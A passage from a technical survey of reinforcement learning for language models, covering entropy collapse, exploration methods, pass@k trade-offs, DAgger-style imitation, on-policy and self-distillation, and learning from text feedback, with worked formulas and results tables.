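where *R* is the largest possible reward. In the example, exp(*R*/β) is about 485 million, so the bound is about a million samples. Even if the learner has worked out which features a good response should have, it still needs the model to write one. Their own algorithm needs few scores and a number of samples that grows only polynomially with *C*, so good coverage is also enough for efficient learning in this setting.

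The theorem implies that rare solutions get harder to learn as the base model's probability for them falls, not that they are impossible to learn. It applies to the worst case and to a simplified kind of policy, so a real language model may do better on real problems. It also doesn't cover a learner that gets good responses from another source, such as a teacher.

Foster and colleagues show that under further assumptions, a learner can do much better by exploring one step at a time. Its performance then depends on the coverage of each token rather than of the whole response. A model that guesses at the 20-step lock has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the whole sequence, but a 50% chance of being right at each step.

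### Open problems in mathematics

All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is a modest size. Meanwhile, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. These results show that AI systems can go beyond the text they learned from and find solutions that nobody had written down.

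These results don't show that training on scores was responsible, because the systems also relied on pretraining and on a great deal of computation while working on each problem. To isolate the effect of scores, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts. A proof can also be new even though each of its steps is familiar, and the model might have had a small but usable chance of producing such a proof before any reinforcement learning.

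Pass@k at large *k* also matters in practice for open problems. If a program can check proofs, one correct attempt in 100,000 is enough, so training that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@100,000 would make a system worse at solving them.

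## Loss of variety and methods that make language models explore, 2025 to 2026

When training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large *k*, researchers suspect that the model has lost variety, which they usually measure by entropy. If the model gives each possible next token a probability *p*, the entropy at that point in the text is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69. At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, at 99% and 1% it is 0.06, and it reaches 0 when the model is certain. Researchers average this figure over all the tokens in many responses.

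### Why entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

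They found that performance on test problems, *R*, followed a simple formula in every run:

*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the training data. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7, the model scores 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. It can't score higher than *b* − *a*, because entropy can't fall below zero. In this account the model buys performance with entropy and stops improving when the entropy runs out. The two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points, and Cui and colleagues could use the early part of a run to predict the later part.

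Entropy falls because training mostly strengthens tokens that were already likely. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the likely token leads to a correct answer and training raises it to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the rare token leads to a correct answer and training raises it to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. For a small update, the general rule is that entropy changes by about

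−Cov(ln *p*, Δ*z*),

where Δ*z* is the change in a token's preference (the number that the softmax formula turns into a probability). Policy gradients change the preference in proportion to the token's advantage, so entropy falls whenever likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues found that this was so for most of training, because the models were usually right when they were confident. It is the same drift towards certainty that can make a softmax policy commit too early in a bandit problem.

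In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) traced the fall in entropy mainly to the tokens of responses with positive advantages. They could control entropy while keeping performance competitive by adjusting the weight of these tokens in the update. They also found that entropy fell further when the training problems were fewer or more alike.

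### High entropy is not the same as good exploration

The formula describes runs in which nobody interfered with entropy. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and then slowly in these runs, so a smooth curve could fit them well even if one didn't cause the other. Jin and colleagues tested whether the link is causal on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They measured its entropy before training, then applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. If models could improve only by losing entropy, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

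A model that always gives the same wrong answer has zero entropy, so lowering entropy doesn't by itself make a model better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO finished with 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while the one trained with another method, DAPO, reached 77.2%.

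Preserving entropy didn't reliably improve performance either. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a method designed to keep entropy up, and its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had begun to write until it hit the length limit, and it almost never gave a final answer. Once nearly every response failed, the responses in most groups all received the same reward, so training had little signal for recovering.

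Entropy may be more useful for predicting performance over many attempts than on a single attempt. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with single-attempt accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 across five sets of mathematics problems. Its correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five sets and reached 0.59. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, the correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy was strongly negative (−0.89).

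Another problem is that entropy counts differences in wording as well as differences in method. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways but always uses the first, and at ten points in the solution it picks either of two synonyms with equal probability. It can write 1,024 versions of the same solution. The synonyms add 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 to the total entropy of the response, while picking either method with equal probability would add only 0.69.

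### Looser limits and more randomness

The simplest remedy changes a limit in PPO and GRPO. Both methods take several update steps on each batch of responses, and they stop raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1 + ε times its value when the model wrote the batch. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% per batch. For a token at 90% the limit is 108%, so likely tokens effectively have no limit. *DAPO* raises the upper ε to 0.28, which lets the 1% token reach 1.28%. If responses containing the token succeed in every batch, it can go from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

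The limit on decreases stays at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy, which rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

In the *DAPO* experiments on a model with 32 billion parameters, this change raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports a much larger gain at the same model size. Looser clipping raised the AIME 2024 score from 21.8% with plain GRPO to 35.6%, but the average over all the benchmarks rose only from 45.8% to 47.2%. Both comparisons measure only single-attempt accuracy, so they don't show whether the models could solve more problems in many attempts.

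Cui and colleagues proposed restricting the updates that reduce entropy most. Their KL-Cov method penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage. In the same comparison it scored 36.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.2% on average, the best average of the four methods. (The run that collapsed to 0.2% used their other method, Clip-Cov, which leaves a random selection of such tokens out of the update.)

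An entropy bonus acts on all tokens. Its strength is hard to set, because a large bonus makes entropy rise sharply and a small one has no effect. Jin and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength during training, which gave the higher accuracy on AIME 2024 described above. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds an entropy term to the advantage of each token, so training favours successful responses in which the model was less certain.

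Developers can also increase randomness by raising the sampling temperature. The software divides every preference by the temperature before turning the preferences into probabilities, so at a temperature of 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled some responses to each prompt at a low temperature and some at a high one, then compared the average rewards to see whether the extra randomness helped. If the high-temperature responses did better, the researchers raised those responses' advantages accordingly. They trained only on the high-temperature responses, giving more weight to the tokens whose probabilities the temperature affected most.

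A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 70.2% on six sets of mathematics problems, against 68.6% with DAPO and 62.7% before training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter model did better with this method than with DAPO in average accuracy (43.6% against 41.0%) and pass@16 (62.1% against 52.3%). Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training preserved rare solutions.

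### Rewards for unusual responses

A more selective approach is to reward the model for responses that differ in content. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, judged content by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a text. They averaged the hidden states over a response's tokens and compressed the result into a list of 512 numbers, *h*. The bonus for the response is

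*h*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*h*, with *M* = λ*I* + Σ *h*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ,

where the sum covers all the responses in the group, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large if few other responses in the group have similar hidden states. For example, suppose each list has just two numbers, three responses have (1, 0) and a fourth has (0, 1). With λ = 1, the three similar responses each get a bonus of 0.25 and the fourth gets 0.5.

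Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to the reward for a correct answer and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. On AIME 2024, their model did as well with 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO did with 256. At large *k*, its pass@k also matched or exceeded that of the original Qwen model, whereas plain GRPO's fell below it. With only a few attempts, its pass@k was slightly lower than plain GRPO's, as was its pass@1.

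A group of responses that are all wrong, which would have no effect under plain GRPO, can now push the model towards the more unusual ones. This helps only if the unusual responses differ in useful ways. In a separate experiment, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to pick varied responses from a large pool. This worked well for strong models but could make results worse for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It also failed with responses sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text has unusual hidden states too.

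### Choosing a strategy before acting

Different random choices of tokens often lead to the same result. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model operating a phone has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a menu of file types. In 16 ordinary samples, the model tapped slightly different points on the name of the current file type and never opened the menu.

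Szot and colleagues at Apple therefore had the model write a short strategy before each action. They sampled the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one, so the plans varied but the model still carried out each one carefully. In the phone example, the 16 samples now included taps on several controls, one of which was the right menu.

During training, the researchers also sometimes showed the model a strategy that had failed on the same task and told it to criticise that strategy and propose another. At other times they showed it a successful strategy as inspiration. The failed strategies were more useful than the successful ones.

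They tested the method on 606 hard programming problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration raised its pass@1 to 73%, so the trained model solved more problems in one attempt than the starting model had in 2,048. The trained model's pass@k was also higher than the starting model's for large *k*. The best of the other training methods reached a pass@1 of 64%. These methods included the one from *Reasoning with Exploration* and a bonus for novelty. Both raised entropy, but neither exceeded the starting model's 69%.

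This is strong evidence in the dispute over whether a base model limits what training can teach. The model had trained on these problems, but it also did better on unseen ones, solving 29.2%, compared with 22.0% after GRPO and 13.5% before training. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra information in error messages, which the model saw when it reconsidered a failed program. The method depends on the model's ability to think of different strategies. It helped at 4 and 8 billion parameters but made almost no difference at 0.6 billion.

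Developers can also fix the strategies in advance. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, used the same five instructions, including one to look for symmetry, for every mathematics problem. In each group of eight responses, five each followed a different instruction and three had none. They also trained the model to reproduce its correct responses without the instruction, because it would not be given one at test time.

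The method raised pass@1 by 5.0% over DAPO for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but brought no improvement for one with 4 billion. Dilkes and colleagues attributed this to the instructions not leading the larger model to new solutions, since they hadn't increased its pass@256 before training. A developer can run this check with little compute before deciding whether to use the method.

### A separate model that explores

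Rewarding a model for novelty can damage it, because most new approaches fail and a reward for mathematics can't detect that the model is getting worse at something else. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, therefore used two copies of the same model, an explorer and a student, and gave a novelty bonus only to the explorer.

They measured novelty with random network distillation. This method uses a small network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to predict its output from the explorer's hidden states. The prediction error is low for familiar kinds of response and high for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus. The explorer received the bonus only for correct responses, because otherwise it could earn reward by writing novel nonsense.

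After training the explorer, they selected its correct responses, discarded any with repetition loops, and kept only the shortest one for each problem. The student learned to reproduce up to 500 of these, then trained with DAPO on correctness alone. In the full version, several explorers worked in parallel, and the student became the starting point for the next round. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five sets of mathematics problems:

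| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with novelty bonus | Explorers and student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% / 73.8% | 45.6% / 74.6% | 45.1% / 74.4% | 51.8% / 83.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% / 56.5% | 29.6% / 60.1% | 29.2% / 59.2% | 34.8% / 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% / 79.9% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 66.5% / 87.6% |

Both measures improved for all three models. All the methods had the same number of reinforcement learning updates, and DAPO still did worse when run four times as long. But the runs were short, with 300 updates on four problems each, and DAPO didn't reduce pass@64 at this scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would prevent the losses that other researchers saw in longer training with more attempts.

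Adding the novelty bonus directly to DAPO made the model's wording more varied but slightly reduced both pass@1 and pass@64. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and other abilities to below their level before training. Tuyls and colleagues got better results from adding a bonus directly, but they used a different bonus, compared it with plain GRPO, and found the largest benefits at up to 256 attempts. Nobody has run both versions under the same conditions at large *k*.

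With the smallest model, the student outscored DAPO on AIME 2024 only when it had both the filter and its own reinforcement learning. It then scored 52.8% with a single explorer, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. It scored 49.8% without the filter, and no higher when it had the filter but not its own reinforcement learning. These differences are small for a test of 30 problems, but they suggest that the explorer's solutions are useful mainly as a starting point for further practice.

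### Changing the weights instead of the words

All the methods so far vary the text that one model writes. Evolution strategies vary the model. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, made 32 copies of a model at each training step and added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. Every copy then answered the training problems, always choosing its most likely token. If copy *n* had noise ε*ₙ* and a score *r̂ₙ* (measured relative to the average of all *N* copies), the weights θ changed by

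θ ← θ + α · (1/*N*) Σ *r̂ₙ*ε*ₙ*.

If copies of the model with a higher value of some weight tended to score better, the update raises that weight. The feedback is still evaluative, but each score applies to a whole set of weights. The update doesn't strengthen particular responses individually, so it puts less direct pressure on the model to repeat them.

Hayes and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Evolution strategies raised pass@k above the starting model's for every *k* from 1 to the maximum of 128. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually did better with a single attempt, but evolution strategies typically caught up at two attempts and led with more. At 32 billion parameters, the lead was clear on only one of three problem sets.

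They also counted the problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained and lost through training. Across three problem sets, the model trained with evolution strategies gained 84 and lost 24, while a released model trained by reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. The released model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time on more than a quarter of the problems it lost.

On these three sets of problems, Hayes and colleagues compared models they had trained with evolution strategies to models other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, so differences in data and settings may explain part of the result. They suggest that evolution strategies preserve variety because the method searches for weights that still work after small random changes. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

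### How these methods compare with bandit methods

Upper confidence bounds depend on a record of how often the learner has tried each action. Half of the methods for language models keep no such record, and the others keep only a partial one:

| Method | Where the variety comes from | What counts as already tried |
|---|---|---|
| Looser clipping | Ordinary sampling, with faster growth for rare successes | Nothing |
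| Entropy bonus or higher temperature | More random choice of tokens | Nothing |
| Hidden-state bonus | Reward for differing from other responses | Responses in the same group |
| Strategies before actions | Random choice of strategies, and reflection on earlier ones | Earlier strategies shown to the model |
| Separate explorer | Reward for unfamiliar correct responses | The explorer's earlier responses |
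| Evolution strategies | Random changes to the weights | Nothing |

Methods with "nothing" in the last column only add or preserve randomness, as epsilon-greedy does. They don't distinguish a response that has failed 1,000 times from one the model has never tried, except through the changes training has made to the probabilities.

The hidden-state bonus comes closest to a bandit method. In linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features, the same formula bounds the error in the learner's estimate of that reward. But Tuyls and colleagues reset *M* for every batch, so a method the model has used thousands of times gets a large bonus if it appears only once in the current group. Random network distillation retains information from earlier batches, but it measures how unfamiliar a response is without estimating how good it might be.

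Counting tries doesn't work directly for texts because the same text almost never occurs twice. Punjwani and Goldblum measured an average entropy of 0.237 per token for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME problems. At that rate, a typical response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about e^−237, or 10^−103. Nearly every response the model writes would therefore have a count of 1. An upper confidence bound would give all untried texts the same unlimited bonus, including nonsense and trivial rewordings of texts that had already failed.

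Researchers can count responses if they group them first. According to Szot and colleagues, Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Rémi Munos applied upper confidence bounds to final answers in 2025. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a model can easily give the same one many times. But this method treats different solutions with the same answer as one action, and it doesn't suit tasks such as programming, which have no short answer to count. Using hidden states avoids this difficulty because one response can count partly towards another, but it helps only if the model represents different strategies differently.

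Random changes also work less well in text than in many other settings. Dilkes and colleagues point out that classical exploration assumes a random change to an action produces another action worth trying. A robot can turn its wheel slightly further and still drive, but a random token in the middle of a proof usually produces nonsense. If the model chooses only among likely tokens, it often writes the same proof in different words.

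A bandit learner can also choose any neglected action directly, but a language model must generate a response before a bonus can reward it. Bonuses can make a rare kind of response more common once it has appeared. Making its first appearance more likely requires a change in how the model generates text, such as a new strategy, a different instruction or altered weights.

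## Combining scores with instruction, 2011 to 2026

A teacher can also supply a rare solution by telling the learner what it should have done. In most of the instructive training described so far, the teacher writes down good behaviour in advance and the learner copies it. Such examples show what to do in situations the teacher gets into, but not how to recover from the learner's own mistakes. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed letting the learner act first and asking the teacher for the right actions afterwards.

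### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

Suppose a learner copies a teacher and makes a mistake on only one step in 1,000 in situations the teacher's examples cover. A mistake may take it into a situation they don't cover, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong. If the error rate is ε and the task has *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps in that case is about ε*T*²/2. For this learner, the expected number is about 5 in a task of 100 steps and nearly 19 in one of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors.

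In DAgger, the method of Ross and his coauthors, the learner performs the task itself, and the teacher labels each situation that came up with the action the teacher would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the collection of examples, retrain the learner on all of them, and repeat. Errors now grow in proportion to the length of the task. If the learner, after this training, makes one mistake per 1,000 steps in the situations it reaches itself, it averages 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

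This guarantee holds only if the learner can agree with the teacher in nearly all of those situations, and if a single mistake does only limited damage when the teacher takes over afterwards. For example, the teacher's labels can help a driver who drifts towards the edge of the road steer back, but they can't help a driver who has already gone over a cliff.

The labels are instructive, but nobody can write them in advance, because the learner's earlier actions determine which situations it encounters. The teacher therefore has to stay available throughout training.

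### A teacher that comments on every token

A language model has the same problem, because it continues from its own words, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model, often a larger one, computes probabilities for the next token at each position. These probabilities show how the teacher would have continued from what the student had written. In 2023 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained students to match these probabilities on the students' own text.

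Let *p*ₜ(*v*) and *q*ₜ(*v*) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v* at position *t*. A common form of the objective is to minimise, over responses that the student samples,

Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) log(*p*ₜ(*v*)/*q*ₜ(*v*)).

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. In October 2025, Thinking Machines described a version that needs less computation because it uses only the token the student sampled. That token's advantage is log(*q*ₜ/*p*ₜ). If the student gave it a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is log 0.25 = −1.39. If the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +0.69.

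In the version that needs less computation, the feedback is evaluative, but a response of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 scores instead of one. The teacher only has to read the response, which takes much less time than writing one. Thinking Machines estimated that the method needed 9 to 30 times less computation than training on solutions the teacher had written, depending on whether the estimate includes the computation used to write them.

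Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, showed that distillation and training on scores change the student in closely related ways. On average, both change the preference for token *v* in proportion to

*p*(*v*) (*f*(*v*) − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average of *f* under the student's probabilities. For scores, *f*(*v*) is the chance of reaching a correct answer after token *v*. For distillation, it is log(*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)).

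The factor *p*(*v*) means that a teacher can't quickly introduce a token that the student finds very unlikely. Suppose only one token leads to a correct answer, and the student gives it a probability of 0.1% while the teacher gives it 90%. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the average update is proportional to 0.001 with scores, 0.009 with distillation and 0.999 with a written example that contains the token. If distillation compares the probabilities of all tokens, the student gets the distillation update every time it reaches that point, without having to sample the right token.

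### How much a few words can add

A teacher's probabilities are one form of detailed feedback, and comments in ordinary language are another. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, studied a problem much like a bandit, except that the learner receives words and never sees its reward. In one example it looks for a hidden solution of *L* steps, with *S* options at each step. They measure difficulty by, roughly, how many attempts in a row can each still reveal something new about the rewards. The last column leaves out constants:

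| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows like | With 5 steps and 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | *S*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | *L* | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 |

Most of the improvement comes from pointing out the first wrong step, although this doesn't name a correct action. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from words is never harder by this measure than learning from rewards, but their theory assumes that the learner can interpret the words and that the words don't mislead it on average.

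### Learning from an error message

Programming environments already produce such feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used it to make a model its own teacher. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes several programs for a problem, and the environment runs them against tests.
2. For each failed program, the software adds the environment's output to the prompt, for example "division by zero" with a line number. If another program in the group passed, the software adds that one too.
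3. With this longer prompt, the model rereads its original program. It writes nothing new, and the software only records the probabilities it now gives to the possible tokens at each position.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The loss is the same as in on-policy distillation, except that *q* now comes from the model that has seen the feedback. Each update holds *q* fixed, because otherwise the model could also make the two sets of probabilities agree by learning to ignore the feedback.

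In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*, and wrote "range(1, n + 1)". The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its program with this feedback, it gave lower probabilities to the tokens that caused *n* to be included, and nearly the same probabilities as before to most others. If the probability of "+ 1" fell from 90% to 10%, its advantage would be log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. GRPO would give every token of the failed program, including the correct ones, the same negative advantage.

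Hübotter and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final evaluation used all the tests on the same problems, so the experiment measures how well a model learns to solve given problems rather than new ones.

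They did use separate test questions in another experiment, on science and tool use. The environment reported only whether a response was right or wrong, so the model's successful responses had to serve as feedback on its failed ones. Over two models and five subjects, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, although GRPO did better in biology with both models.

The programming gains came partly from the words in the feedback and partly from the separate advantage for each token. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number per program, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by a smaller margin. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the environment's output as feedback, 42.6% with only a successful program, and 48.3% with both.

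This kind of self-teaching requires a model that can diagnose its own mistakes. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size, and an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates to SDPO's helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Rewriting an answer after criticism

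In SDPO, the model rereads its failed attempt but doesn't write a new one. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, the model writes a second answer after reading a critic's comments. The critic is available only during training, so the model has to learn to answer well without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers usually taught the model to use the criticism, but its first answers were no better than those of a model trained on single answers.

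The first of their two methods trains the model to give the second answer directly from the original prompt. It weights each second answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* answers. If one of eight first answers is correct and all eight second answers are, each second answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the method instead subtracted the average reward of the second answers, as GRPO does, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing in the case where the criticism worked best.

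The second method adds ordinary training in predicting the critic's comments. This provides a signal for every token of every comment, even when no answer is correct. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved on its first answer, without any criticism:

| Problems | Before training | GRPO on single answers | GRPO on both answers | Learning second answers | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
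| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The gains are very large on two of the three kinds of puzzle and modest on mathematics. The first method did clearly worse when Song and colleagues replaced the comments with "Your previous answer was correct" or "incorrect", so the content of the comments mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion, so some of the improvement may come from the student learning what a much stronger model already knew. A critic of the student's own size might help much less.

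Criticism can also help when every response in a group fails. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model all its failed responses to a prompt, along with a critic's comments, and had it write new ones. If the original group contained no success and one of the new responses was correct, that response replaced a failure. In a group of eight, this raises the mean reward from 0 to 0.125, so the replacement has an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure has an advantage of −0.125 (the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation). On conversation and writing tasks judged by a language model, the method needed a little under half as many training steps to match the final result of training on the same judge's scores.

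### Scores and hints from the same message

In the first section's example of a user correcting a model, the user graded the last step and said what to do instead in the same message. Wang and colleagues separate these two parts into what they call the evaluative and directive signals. After each reply, a judge model reads what happened next, such as the user's answer or an error message. It rates the reply several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the message contains a useful correction and, if so, writes a short hint.

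The hint works like the error message in SDPO. The model recomputes the probabilities of the tokens in its reply with the hint in the prompt, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the hint towards these. The total loss is the ordinary policy gradient loss plus this distillation loss, with equal weights. A complaint that names the mistake can contribute to both losses, while "Thanks, looks good" contributes only to the policy gradient loss.

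Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users who shared one model. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions the model needed before its opening reply suited the user three times in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with scores only and 29.7 with hints only.

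Hints did badly alone, even though they contain more information than scores. Wang and colleagues point out that many messages contain no usable hint, whereas the judge can score every reply. The quality of the hints also mattered. In a test with a larger model, choosing the hint that changed the model's likely tokens least led to success in about 12.5 sessions. Picking a hint at random took 16.1, slightly worse than the 15.8 for scores alone. The simulated users wanted simple things (the teaching assistant was satisfied with any reply of at least 100 tokens), so these figures may be a poor guide to real users.

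### A few worked solutions

For problems on which the model always fails, a developer can also return to plain instruction, in small amounts. Cai and colleagues repeated the following cycle three times. They sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem to measure how hard it was for the current model. A teacher then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model had rarely or never solved. The model learned to reproduce these solutions, then trained with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

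They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On three sets of competition and textbook mathematics, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, but fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the trained model solved 226 of these.

Results varied widely around the average of −0.5. Reinforcement learning alone raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. For Qwen3-8B, the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems together added only about 3 points to the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

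How much of the gain comes from the teacher's solutions is unknown, because the method also chose problems by difficulty and Cai and colleagues didn't test either change without the other. Separating the effects would take one run with the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, and another with the same choice of problems but no solutions. Each model saw only 60 to 103 solutions, compared with roughly 1,950 training problems. But the solutions could well account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every *k*.

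The model may also have learned from the solutions how to finish and format its answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 20% of the MATH500 problems on its first attempt, which is surprisingly low because Punjwani and Goldblum measured an average of 61% for the smaller Qwen3-4B on five sets of mathematics problems. Perhaps many responses ran out of tokens or didn't present the final answer in the expected form. If so, a few dozen complete, well-formatted solutions could raise the scores considerably without making the model better at mathematics.

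### When the teacher misleads

In all these methods, a teacher gives feedback on text that the student wrote, which may be quite unlike anything the teacher would write. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested how reliable this feedback is. They collected correct and incorrect solutions from a student with 1.7 billion parameters and looked at the tokens of the final answer. A teacher with 4 billion parameters gave negative advantages to 20.4% of the correct answers and positive advantages to 40.8% of the incorrect ones, for an overall error rate of 30.6%. A teacher with 235 billion parameters had an error rate of 50.6% because it gave nearly every answer a negative advantage.

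These figures probably overstate the harm. By the end of a solution, the student is often almost certain of its answer. If the student assigns a correct answer a probability of 99.9% and the teacher assigns it 99%, the advantage is log(0.99/0.999) = −0.009. This counts as a wrong signal, but it has almost no effect on training.

Ding and Zhang also found that the student improved about equally whether it trained on all its solutions, only those with misleading signals, or only those without. They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability under the student. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose about as much as it had with the teacher. Choshen and colleagues had likewise found that a constant reward worked nearly as well as a real one in their translation experiments.

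Part of what looks like learning from a teacher may therefore be the student learning to avoid its own unlikely tokens. But the experiment used one small student on mathematics problems, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens both with the teacher and with the fixed advantage. It may have improved mainly by working for longer, which it could already do. A student that lacked a necessary fact could not have learned it from a fixed advantage.

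Armandpour and colleagues measured the teacher's usefulness more directly. At points where a response could branch, they had the student finish the response many times after each likely token, to estimate which tokens really led to correct answers. They then compared the best direction for an update with the direction in which the teacher was pushing. A score of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 that they are unrelated. They tested two small students with eight teachers each, including the student itself with a solution in its prompt:

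| Student and questions | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, reading comprehension | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reading comprehension | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, general knowledge | 0.012 | 0.028 |

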